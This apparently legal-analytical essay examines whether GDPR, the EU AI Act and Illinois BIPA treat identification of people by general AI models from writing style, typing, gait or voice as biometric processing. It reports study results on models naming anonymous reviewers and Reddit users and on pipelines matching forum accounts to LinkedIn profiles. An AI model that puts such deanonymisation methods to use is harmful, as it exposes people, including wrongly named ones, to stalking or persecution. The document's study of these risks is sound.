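# Behavioural Biometrics Law and the Ability of General AI Models to Identify People

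## Behavioural traces and the three laws

Behavioural biometrics means recognising or classifying people by measured patterns in how they move, type, speak or act. It uses behavioural traces, which are records of what people do, such as the timing of their key presses, a video of them walking, a recording of their voice or a text they wrote. Until recently, identifying someone from such a trace took an expert or a system designed for the task. General AI models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, can now do it for many pieces of writing. Three laws may apply when they do: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA).

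Journals and conferences send submissions to other experts in the field, whose reviews are usually unsigned. A scientist who receives a harsh review of her paper might paste it into a chatbot and ask who wrote it.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, put much the same question to several leading models. Each model got one text and one prompt, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. One of the texts was a review from the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Claude Fable 5.2, a general model from Anthropic, named the right person and gave its reasons. The reviewer had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", taken a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. The position on growth narrowed the field to a few specialists,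 and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of those. The model put its confidence at 27%. On about 15,000 unsigned reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

None of this resembles the machinery that people usually have in mind when they talk about biometrics.

### How a behavioural biometric system works

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the usual stages of biometric recognition in its guidance *Biometric recognition*, which it is revising after a change in the law. The first stage is capture, in which a device records someone to produce a sample, such as a photograph or a video of them walking. An algorithm then extracts features from the sample, usually as a string of numbers that looks nothing like the original. In enrolment, the operator stores those numbers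 as a reference for a particular person, called a template. Later the system captures a new sample, extracts the same features and measures how similar the two sets are. Two samples from one person never match exactly, so someone must choose a threshold, the score at which the system treats them as coming from the same person.

Typing is a good example because the numbers are so small. The raw record lists when each key was pressed and released. A program can use this record to calculate the hold time (how long a key stays down) and the flight time between two consecutive keys. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) distinguishes four flight times, depending on whether timing starts and stops at a press or a release. The example below uses the time from the release of one key to the press of the next.

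Suppose an office worker, Ana, has a password that starts with "cat". She presses c at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 101, presses a at 173 and releases it at 277, then presses t at 387 and releases it at 475. Her three hold times are 101, 104 and 88 milliseconds, and the two gaps between keys are 72 and 110. When Ana enrolled, she typed the password several times, and the system stored her average and standard deviation (roughly how much she usually varies) for each of these five measurements. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009) lists this method as one of the classical ways to model a user, along with clustering and neural networks.

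This simple system scores a new attempt by taking the distance between each number and Ana's average, dividing it by her usual variation, and averaging the five results. A low score means a close match.

| Feature (milliseconds) | Ana's average | Her usual variation | Ana this morning | A colleague who knows the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c held down | 95 | 10 | 101 | 80 |
| gap from c to a | 60 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
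| a held down | 110 | 10 | 104 | 135 |
| gap from a to t | 120 | 20 | 110 | 180 |
| t held down | 85 | 5 | 88 | 105 |
| **Score** | | | **0.62** | **2.8** |

With a threshold of 1.5, the system lets Ana in and turns the colleague away, though both typed the right letters. Then Ana cuts her finger, and every measurement is two standard deviations from her average. Her score is now 2.0, so she can't log in. Her employer could let her in by raising the threshold to 2.5, but at 3.0 the colleague would get in as well. Real typists' scores overlap much more than these invented ones, and the ICO warns that some error always remains, so nobody should treat a match as a fact.

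*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) notes that operators typically enrol a user once and then rely on the template for weeks or months, while the user's typing may drift away from it. The study tracked four matching methods weekly for eight weeks, because the method that looks best on the first day may also age fastest.

Typing samples of a password are easy to compare because the text is fixed. When people type whatever they like, a system needs features that do not depend on the words. The cross-device study uses 24 medians taken over a whole stretch of typing, such as the median hold time and the median of each of the four flight times, so Ana's e-mails and her shopping list would each be reduced to 24 numbers.

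### Verification, identification and categorisation

Those numbers can be used for different purposes. In the log-in example, Ana has said who she is, and the system compares her typing only with her own template. This is verification, or one-to-one matching. Airport passport gates do the same with faces. *A Survey of Biometric keystroke Dynamics* (2009) distinguishes static verification, which happens at fixed moments such as log-in, from continuous verification, which lasts as long as the person types. A continuous system would detect the colleague typing at Ana's desk after she had logged in.

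Identification starts without a claimed name. For example, an employer may want to know who typed a rude message on a shared computer. The system compares the typing with every template it holds and picks the most similar, or gives no name if none is close enough. A false match is much more likely than when checking a claimed name, because the system makes many comparisons instead of one. If a wrong template passes the threshold once in a thousand comparisons, a single false claim has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. A search of a thousand templates has about a 63% chance of matching at least one wrong person, if the comparisons are independent.

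Categorisation assigns people to groups without identifying them. A program might use Ana's typing rhythm to put her in an age band, which requires information about how people of different ages type but no template of Ana herself. The ICO's *Biometrics insight report* counts categorisation and profiling as biometrics in a broad sense. It also notes that some of these uses, including keystroke analysis to classify people, may fall outside the UK's legal definition of biometric data.

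The scientist with the unsigned review wants identification. She has no name to check and is asking for one.

### What a general-purpose model does differently

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Claude, for example, drafts letters and fixes code. Anthropic did not design it to recognise reviewers, and it has no enrolment process. The ICO points out that a conventional system can identify a person only if they are already in its database, and the reviewer never enrolled in one.

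Publication seems to take the place of enrolment. Desai and colleagues found that a model's success at naming a writer depended on how much of that person's writing was probably in its training text. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) by running it over enormous quantities of text. People who had published a great deal were easy to name, while those unfamiliar to the model were nearly impossible to name. The developer gathered the text for another purpose, and the model's ability to recognise some of the writers was a side effect.

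No one can locate a given reviewer's record in a model's weights, but one experiment in the paper suggests that the model holds something that works like a biometric template. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, only Reddit usernames and the forum each user posted in, and told it to write comments in each person's style. They then showed the imitations to the same model and asked who had written them. It named the imitated user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and had already recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognised. This suggests that a username and a forum are enough for the model to produce a usable profile of how someone writes, though the result does not show that the imitations would fool a human reader, because the model was the only judge.

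A model's single guess at a person's identity is comparable to a journal editor recognising a colleague's unsigned review by the objections she has heard from that colleague at conferences for twenty years. No one would call her memory a biometric database. The comparison gets weaker with scale, since the model has been trained on text from millions of people and anyone with an account can question it.

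The model also fits the rest of the conventional pipeline only loosely. A keystroke system measures features that its designers chose in advance, while the model uses anything in the text, including its content. The wellbeing researcher gave himself away partly by what he knew. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, traditionally tries to set subject matter aside, but the model mixes the two. The model gives a confidence level, and the user sets the threshold by deciding whether 27% is high enough to act on. Deletion may be the most important difference in practice. Ana's employer can erase her template immediately, but a writer who takes down twenty years of posts does not change the weights of existing models.

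### Four test traces

Four traces make useful test cases, because the three laws do not sort them alike.

- **Typing rhythm.** A log-in page records when Ana's keys go down and up.
- **Gait on video.** A camera in a station films a man from behind. His face never appears, but his walk does.
- **A recorded voice.** Someone records a work meeting, and one of the speakers never gives her name.
- **An unsigned text.** This is the peer review, as plain characters with no handwriting and no typing data.

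The first two items on that list reveal little about a person's thoughts. A voice recording contains both the sound of the speaker and her words, so a transcript of the meeting removes the voice and leaves a text much like the review. The ICO classes voice as a physical characteristic, alongside faces and fingerprints, and classes typing, gait and handwriting as behavioural ones. Its examples do not include writing style. The lists are only illustrations, so the omission does not settle whether writing style counts, but it shows how far the usual idea of biometrics is from the case of the scientist and her chatbot.

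### The three laws in outline

The European Union adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) to protect people whose personal data others process. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to process the data, and the processors who work for them. It also applies to organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, but it exempts purely personal or household activity. National supervisory authorities enforce it with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation.

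The same two institutions adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act covers providers who put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and also puts duties on deployers, who use AI systems professionally (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the European Commission share enforcement. Fines for practices the Act bans can reach €35 million, and more for the largest companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from them and test their models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

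BIPA is a 2008 Illinois law enforced through private lawsuits. As amended in 2024 by the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, it binds private entities, from individuals to corporations, but not state or local government agencies. A person can sue a company for $1,000 if it violated their rights negligently and $5,000 if it did so recklessly or intentionally, or for actual damages if those are higher. The amendment also limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could once have claimed 500 violations, or $500,000 at the lower rate, but that claim is now worth $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*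 (2026). A class action by 10,000 workers would still come to $10 million at that rate.

### Purpose, use and capability

A law that regulates a technology needs a trigger, a fact that brings a product or person under the law. Three possible triggers come up repeatedly for systems that can recognise people.

A purpose test depends on what the maker intends the thing for. EU toy-safety rules cover a doll that its maker intends for children's play, but not a collector's doll labelled as one. The AI Act relies heavily on a similar notion, "intended purpose", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the use for which the provider intends a system. A use test depends on what somebody does. Owning a phone and driving are both legal, but a driver who texts at the wheel commits an offence. A capability test depends on what the thing can do, even if it never does it. EU law classes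 a scooter built to go faster than 45 kilometres an hour as a motorcycle, however slowly its owner rides.

The three tests give different results for the unsigned review. Anthropic sells Claude as a general assistant, so a pure purpose test would probably not cover it. A use test would cover the scientist once she asks for a name, and perhaps the company that runs the chatbot for her. A capability test would cover the model before anyone used it.

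Legislators also mix the three. The AI Act already has a capability test for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can be classed as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A newer provision covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains the provision's scope in a recital (an opening passage giving reasons for an EU law). Providers may not market a system that they intend for making such material. They also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, whatever they intended, unless they have put reasonable safeguards in place. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for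 the purpose of making the material. The recital adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

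## What general models can infer about who someone is

How much these legal tests matter depends on how well the models can name people from a text and on how they do it.

### Three routes to a name

An unsigned text can reveal its writer through its style, its content or a match with outside records. Style includes spelling, punctuation, sentence length and favourite words. Content includes details such as the writer's job, home town or unusual opinions. Matching compares the text with records already tied to a name or an account, such as professional profiles or a conference's list of reviewers.

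In the wellbeing researcher's review, the spelling and syntax were style clues, while his remarks about his field and economic growth were content clues. Nobody gave the model any records, though a journal editor could have given it a list of invited reviewers.

The routes overlap, because someone searching many records still has to compare either style or content. The distinction still matters because laws on biometrics mostly concern measured traits of a person. A punctuation habit looks at least a little like such a trait, but a sentence in which someone mentions their job does not, and using that sentence to find them on LinkedIn is ordinary detective work.

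### One text and one question

The 55% success rate came from reviews for ICML 2020. The conference never published the reviews or who wrote them, so no model can have memorised the answers. One member of Desai and colleagues' team had helped run the conference, and only he had access to the reviews. He sent the models only the text of the reviews and kept the key that linked them to reviewers.

The team also collected 3,541 other texts. Six researchers contributed 398 of these, all private reviews, from their own files. The rest appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so the model cannot have seen them in training. The team removed names, e-mail addresses and bylines but left in references to the writer's own earlier work. They avoided chat apps because, in an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's e-mail address while attributing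 a text the account holder had written.

The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Model (developer) | ICML 2020 reviews | Recent short stories | Recent Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 55.5% | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 37.7% | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 22.3% | 22.8% | 5.2% |
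| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 5.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

On the reviews, the best model did ten times as well as the worst when asked the same question. The two Claude models were released less than two months apart, and the newer one named nearly twice the share of Reddit users. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five whose weights anyone can download, was rarely right but reported an average confidence of 43% on the recent public texts. An inaccurate but confident model may be worse for the people it wrongly names than a model that is good at the task.

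Accuracy varies widely between writers. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% (one comment out of 47) for those with none. The pattern was similar for short stories. The model named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, but correctly attributed only 4% of stories by authors with no profile there.

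Accuracy also depended on the forum's subject, with the same model identifying who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one where people put questions to anthropologists. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have trained on more text from programming forums to make their models better at coding. If so, training meant to improve coding also made programmers easier to identify.

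ICML reviewers publish as part of their job, so the 55% figure describes an unusually exposed group. Ordinary forum users were harder to identify, but Claude Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 Reddit users in the test from at least one comment.

Besides exposure, a model's ability to identify someone can depend on its reasoning effort, a user-controlled setting for roughly how long it works on a problem before answering. The researchers varied this setting on Reddit comments and grouped the accounts by how familiar the model rated each username. For accounts that Claude Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, more effort made no real difference to accuracy (88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest). For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. That group had only 19 accounts, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the direction makes sense because a faint memory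 takes more work to recover. A user willing to pay for more computing can therefore identify some of the less familiar people, so the number of people a model can name is not fixed when training ends.

The models seldom refused, although the product used to access a model could affect how often it did. Through the programming interface for software developers, Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model gave no answer for 323, mostly because of the harm a wrong name could do.

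### How much of this is style?

Desai and colleagues used 34 new research papers on language and computing to test whether a model recognises a person's writing or just lists people who work on the subject. When they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked who works on the problem, one of its two suggestions was an author of the paper 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it. For journal reviews, the model identified the reviewer in 2% of cases from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and in 28% from the review itself.

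So the subject alone does not explain the results, at least for reviews. But the test does not isolate style either, because a full review also contains content such as the reviewer's opinions, pet objections and reading habits. Some reviewers also cite their own work, which is close to signing the review. Claude Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not, though only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews had such a citation.

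The models' own explanations suggest that they use both style and content. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing the combination of her clipped, subject-dropping sentences and her kind of theme. On the ICML reviews, its explanations tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research when it was right, and the layout of the review when it was wrong. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached the name, but it fits the other results. The experiment tests style and content together, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

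Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, tried to get closer to style alone by studying the prompts people type into a chatbot, which are short and practical and leave little room for self-expression. Half of the prompts in their collection had fewer than 98 characters. They took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users of a public ChatGPT service and trained several conventional classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort new examples into known groups. The best one picked the right user from a single prompt 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

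Classifiers, not a general-purpose model, identified the users here, and they needed samples from every user in advance, much as a keystroke system does at enrolment. The company that runs a chatbot would have such samples for all its customers.

Patel and colleagues conclude that people can be identified by their choice of words, not by the meaning of their prompts. A classifier that mainly counted words and word pairs reached 63% accuracy, while one that used a numerical summary of the meaning reached 52%. I think this conclusion goes too far, because word counts also capture subject matter. Someone who asks about the same video game every evening is easy to identify by vocabulary, whatever their style. The classifier closest to pure style used ten measurements, such as average word length and the share of punctuation marks, and was right only 25% of the time.

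A second reason for caution about the 64% is that the right user was always among the candidates in that test. Patel and colleagues also tested whether the system could tell enrolled users from strangers. With the threshold set so that it wrongly accepted 1% of strangers, the word-counting classifier recognised only about 17% of prompts from enrolled users.

### Recall and precision

Researchers use two numbers, recall and precision, because a searcher cannot judge from a single accuracy figure how far to trust a particular name. Recall is the share of the people who could be found that she names correctly, and precision is the share of the names she gives that are correct.

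At the rates Desai and colleagues report for the recent public texts, a searcher who gave 1,000 such texts to Claude Fable 5.2 and believed every answer would get about 270 right names and 730 wrong ones, so recall and precision would both be 27%. If she kept only the answers for which the model reported a confidence of at least 25%, she would have 250 names, about 217 right and 33 wrong. The cutoff would remove nearly 700 wrong names and about 50 right ones, raising precision to 87% and lowering recall only to about 22%.

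Claude Fable 5.2 understates its confidence, so its answer about the scientist's reviewer is likely to have a better chance of being right than the stated 27%. That chance is probably still lower than 87%, since 27% is just above the line and the 87% average includes answers with much higher confidence.

The threshold depends on what the searcher wants. A stalker with one target may accept a weak lead that he can check himself. At low precision, a government looking for critics among a million accounts would get tens of thousands of wrong names, and the people wrongly named would suffer the consequences.

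### Matching accounts against outside records

The clearest evidence on matching comes from experiments that a research team published in February 2026. The team found 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the correct matches were known. It then had a model strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and tested whether language models could find each person's forum account among about 89,000. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, a search for similar summaries produced a shortlist, and other models picked the best match or declined to pick one.

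At 90% precision, recall was about 55%, with roughly 540 correct matches, 60 wrong ones and nearly 390 profiles left unmatched. With a smaller pool of 1,000 accounts, recall at the same precision rose to 68%. At 99% precision, recall with the full pool was still 45%.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 method that had linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public ratings on IMDb. The method needs data in columns, so they converted each profile into a list of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. Its recall at 90% precision was 0.1%, or about one person out of 987. It fails mostly because forum posts are free text, not tables. A human investigator could always have read the posts and made the connection, but not for 89,000 accounts.

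Two further experiments used only Reddit and treated each person's posts as if they came from two accounts. In one, the team tried to link what 9,781 people wrote in the largest film forum with what they wrote in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 8.5% overall, 3% for people who had discussed one film in both places, and 48% for those who had discussed ten or more in both. In the other, the team split 5,000 people's posting histories into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap so that the halves would not cover the same events. The models matched about a third of the people at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000.

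In some ways, these tests are easier than identifying people in real life. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are probably less guarded in what they post than people who want to stay hidden. In most of the tests, every person also had a match to find. For the Reddit histories, the team estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the method would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

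The models matched people by content, mostly by comparing summaries of their jobs, places and interests. These summaries leave out most of a person's style.

Records also help when the comparison involves style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to identify who wrote news articles. The system measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and gives the model these measurements along with the texts. When it searched the web for candidates, its list of 20 contained the true author for 1.2% of 1,000 articles. With a database of journalists and their earlier articles, the figure was 78%. When the system had to decide whether a particular suspect had written an article, the measurements helped only modestly, raising its F1 score, which combines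 precision and recall, from about 0.5 to 0.65.

Newer models depend less on such a database, but records still help. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 ICML's public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on 2,000 of the conference's reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

### Rewriting as a defence

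Writers could try to hide their style by having a model rewrite their texts. Desai and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style and keep the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the 398 private reviews, from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on research papers. The rewriting did little to hide famous writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom the model rated very familiar, it recognised 32 before the rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards.

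Patel and colleagues found a similar partial effect with prompts. Swapping some adjectives and adverbs for synonyms did not change accuracy, but rephrasing the whole prompt lowered it from 64% to 43%. That is still hundreds of times better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the fingerprint as vanishing.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to remove style from writing. It uses a small language model to describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite new texts to hide those habits. On blog posts by ten authors, the rewriting lowered the F1 score of a classifier trained to identify them from 66 to 26 out of 100. On Google reviews by nine people, the score fell from 77 to 21. Ordinary paraphrasing, with no description of the author's habits, lowered the scores to 37 and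 29. Retraining the classifier on rewritten reviews raised its score from 21 to 35, so an opponent who knows about the method can partly counter it.

These numbers look better than those for the general models, but the classifiers chose among only nine or ten people and had learned from each one's original writing, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 had to find a name among everyone it had ever read about. Khan and colleagues suspect that their classifier was still using leftover content. That would also explain why rewriting did so little to disguise research papers, which keep their argument and subject when the wording changes. Rewriting would probably do even less against a searcher who matches summaries, since that method discards the wording.

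Having an AI write the text from the start seems to hide people better. A commercial detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for at most 4% of those. This may be partly because well-known experts might use AI less for their reviews.

### Voice, gait and typing

All of these experiments used written text. Patel and colleagues group prompts with keystrokes, mouse movements and gait, because a system can record any of them without the person doing anything special, but they tested only prompts. These results don't show how well a general model would identify Ana from her key timings, or the man in the station from his walk.

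How recognisable writers are to a model depends on how much of their named writing it has seen. Hardly anyone publishes their keystroke timings under their own name, but broadcasters and politicians have many hours of recorded speech online. If exposure works the same way for sound, voice would be more of a concern than typing. This is a guess that would need its own experiment.

Khan and colleagues warn that a transcript of a meeting or call can keep a speaker's habits of phrasing even after someone has disguised the sound of the voice. They did not test transcripts, but if they are right, altering the unnamed speaker's voice in the recorded meeting would not hide her from someone who has an exact transcript.

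## What the GDPR means by biometric data

Someone who turns the unnamed speaker's recorded voice into a voiceprint and searches a database for her is processing biometric data under the GDPR. It is much less clear how the law treats someone who pastes the transcript into a chatbot and asks who she is. The same uncertainty applies to the unsigned review, for which no recording ever existed.

The answer matters because the GDPR bans using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Kindt, in *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union*, counts ten exceptions and finds them vague, but few would help the scientist who received the harsh review. One is explicit consent, which she can't request from a person whose name she doesn't know. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public. Lawyers still argue about its scope, but it hardly fits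 a reviewer who sent an unsigned review to an editor. If the review is not biometric data, she has to follow only the ordinary rules for personal data, which are easier to satisfy.

### A definition and a condition

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) deals with biometric data in two articles. Article 4(14) defines it as personal data that results from "specific technical processing", relates to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and can "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. It gives facial images and dactyloscopic data (fingerprints and similar prints) as examples.

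*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". It also bans processing health data and data that reveal political opinions, but biometric data are the only item on its list with a condition about purpose. Health records are therefore sensitive however they are used, while biometric data become sensitive through their use, as Jasserand (2016) points out in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*.

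Data can therefore meet the definition and still fall outside the ban. Suppose a shopping site reduces Ana's typing to 24 medians that are distinctive enough to tell her apart from its other customers. These medians are biometric data. The ban does not apply if the site uses them only to guess her age band and decide which coats to show her, because its purpose is categorisation. It does apply if the site later uses the same medians to work out which customer is browsing without logging in.

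Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use*, object that biometric data used for purposes other than identification get no more protection than an e-mail address. In one of their cases, a company identifies a user by username and then classifies her by her physical or behavioural traits. Similarly, the site could study Ana's typing for signs of emotion while knowing who she was. It would know her name from her username, which is not biometric data, so the ban would apply only if the result counted as health data or belonged to another sensitive category. Under the GDPR, a site that does not intend to identify anyone is expected to avoid extracting features that could identify people. But Bisztray and colleagues argue that the site would not have to remove those features if doing so made the data useless.

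The drafting history explains some of this awkwardness. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced did not mention biometric data. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a definition that did not mention technical processing, and it left biometric data off the list of sensitive data. The European Parliament added biometric data to the list in 2014 without a purpose condition. Later that year the Council, which represents the member states, asked for the words "specific technical processing". The purpose condition appeared only in the last round of negotiations, and Jasserand found little in the record to explain what the legislators intended by it.

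Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the ban covers Ana's ordinary log-in, the standard use of keystroke biometrics. The definition refers to data that "allow or confirm" identification, and Jasserand reads "allow" as meaning identification and "confirm" as meaning verification. She argues that "unique identification" describes how firmly the data must be tied to a person, so the ban covers both. Bisztray and colleagues cite two legal commentators, Bygrave and Tosoni, who conclude that the ban does not cover verification because Article 9 mentions only identifying. Recital 51 does not settle the question, since it refers to "unique identification or authentication" as if these were different things, and authentication most likely means verification. Kindt considers the point uncertain and would prefer a law that explicitly treated verification more lightly, since verification does not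 need a central database.

These disagreements also affect the AI Act. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, but under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data*, the term should be interpreted in the light of Article 4(14) of the GDPR.

### Typing, gait and voice

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ana's typing data qualify because they are tied to her account. Nobody knows the name of the man in the station, but Jasserand explains that in data protection law, identifying someone means distinguishing them from a group, even if their civil identity is unknown. An operator who can follow the man from camera to camera has singled him out. The speaker at the meeting is identifiable too, since her colleagues know her voice. Whether the unsigned review is personal data depends on who holds it and what means they have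 of finding the author. The rest of this discussion assumes that it is.

The GDPR does not explain "specific technical processing". Bisztray and colleagues conclude that it starts only when a system extracts features, so capturing and storing a sample is not enough. Kindt similarly concludes that the definition of biometric data excludes stored voice recordings and faces captured by security cameras. Both rely partly on recital 51, under which photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication.

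On this view, the station video, however clear, is not biometric data until software measures the man's stride. The meeting recording becomes biometric data when someone extracts a voiceprint. With typing, only a small calculation separates the raw data from biometric data. A program gets a hold time by subtracting one recorded time from another, so if the processing starts with extraction, the data's legal status changes at that subtraction.

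Jasserand thinks data becomes biometric at an earlier stage. She treats the face or fingertip itself as the raw material, so an image of it can already be biometric data if it is good enough for recognition, which depends on things like light and resolution. Legislators have defined biometric data differently in other EU laws. *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, by Sumer, Menendez and colleagues, describes the rules for the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European police forces and border guards. Those rules treat photographs as biometric data without requiring any technical processing but leave out behavioural characteristics, so they would cover a photograph of the man's face but not his walk.

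The other two parts of the definition, the type of characteristic and unique identification, cause less trouble for these traces. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities that advised on the law before the GDPR, listed keystroke and gait analysis as typical behavioural biometrics. Jasserand classes voice as behavioural and the ICO classes it as physical, but the definition covers both. A good enough system can uniquely identify a walker or a speaker from a good enough recording, but may not from a poor one.

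The table applies the definition and the purpose condition to all four traces.

| Trace | Specific technical processing | Type of characteristic | Unique identification | Purpose of identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's typing rhythm | Starts when a program calculates hold and flight times | Behavioural | Yes, if her template separates her from other people | Disputed for log-in, met when looking for whoever typed a rude message |
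| Gait on video | None until software measures the walk | Behavioural | Depends on the film and the system | Met only if someone uses the measurements to find or recognise him |
| Recorded voice | None until software extracts a voiceprint | Physical or behavioural | Likely with a clear recording | Met only if someone uses the voiceprint to find or recognise her |
| Unsigned text | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Met when the scientist asks for a name |

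The gait template from the video clearly meets the GDPR's definition of biometric data, and the open question is what the operator does with it. With the unsigned review, the scientist's purpose is obvious, but the review may not meet the definition.

Her purpose matters, and so does that of the company that runs the chatbot for her. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but only if they have no connection with professional life. A complaint about a journal review probably doesn't qualify, even if she is only curious. Where the exemption does apply, the regulation still covers those who provide the means of processing, under recital 18.

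### Is writing style a behavioural characteristic?

No court has decided whether writing style is a behavioural characteristic under Article 4(14), whether analysing text with a language model counts as specific technical processing, or how probable a match must be to amount to unique identification. Scholars have debated all three questions, but mostly for other kinds of data, such as fingerprints or web browsing.

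Krausová (2018), in *Online Behavior Recognition*, makes the fullest case for a broad reading. She studied companies that recognise internet users by how they browse, without cookies or log-ins. The GDPR does not define behavioural characteristics, so she starts from the Working Party's examples, which include patterns that indicate subconscious thinking, such as signs of lying. She reasons that if patterns of moving and thinking count once a device can record them, then so do the ways people use a device and search for content. She also uses a technical taxonomy that divides behavioural biometrics into five kinds, one based on authorship. Specialists, at least, have long counted writing among the behaviours that can identify people.

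The reviewer's British spelling and slightly foreign syntax fit this reading well, because they are habits that he probably didn't think about as he wrote and that a program can measure. It is hard to see why typing rhythm should count as a behavioural characteristic but not sentence rhythm.

His statement that he was a wellbeing researcher is different, because it is a fact about his job. His position on economic growth falls in between. Krausová's reading might include it, since she treats what people search for as a sign of their state of mind. But on that reading, almost anything a person expresses would be a behavioural characteristic. The GDPR's definition of personal data also refers to a person's mental, economic, cultural and social identity, while its definition of biometric data mentions only physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. This suggests that the drafters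 did not want biometric data to cover everything that makes someone recognisable.

A model may use both style and content. Krausová considers a similar mixture, a system that combines a person's behaviour with technical data about their device. She argues that the result is still biometric data, because the processing has to relate to behavioural characteristics but not solely to them. By this reasoning, the whole attribution of the review would fall under the definition as long as style contributed something, though that would be difficult to prove.

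The method that models used to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles clearly falls outside the definition, however well it worked, because it compared facts about people's lives rather than measurements of their behaviour. A simple program that counted commas would be more likely to qualify because it would measure how people write.

Bulgakova (2026), in *Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection*, takes the opposite view to Krausová, arguing that digitally generated behavioural data do not, as a rule, allow "stable and unequivocal identification" of a person. Because companies mostly use these data to predict what people will do, Bulgakova argues that they should fall under the GDPR's rules on profiling and not the ban in Article 9. People do behave inconsistently online, and the same person may write carefully to a journal and carelessly to a friend.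 But the results on the ICML reviews are hard to reconcile with a general claim of instability. A model identified more than half of the reviewers, so it must have recognised something stable that carried over from their other writing, though this may have been their research interests more than their style.

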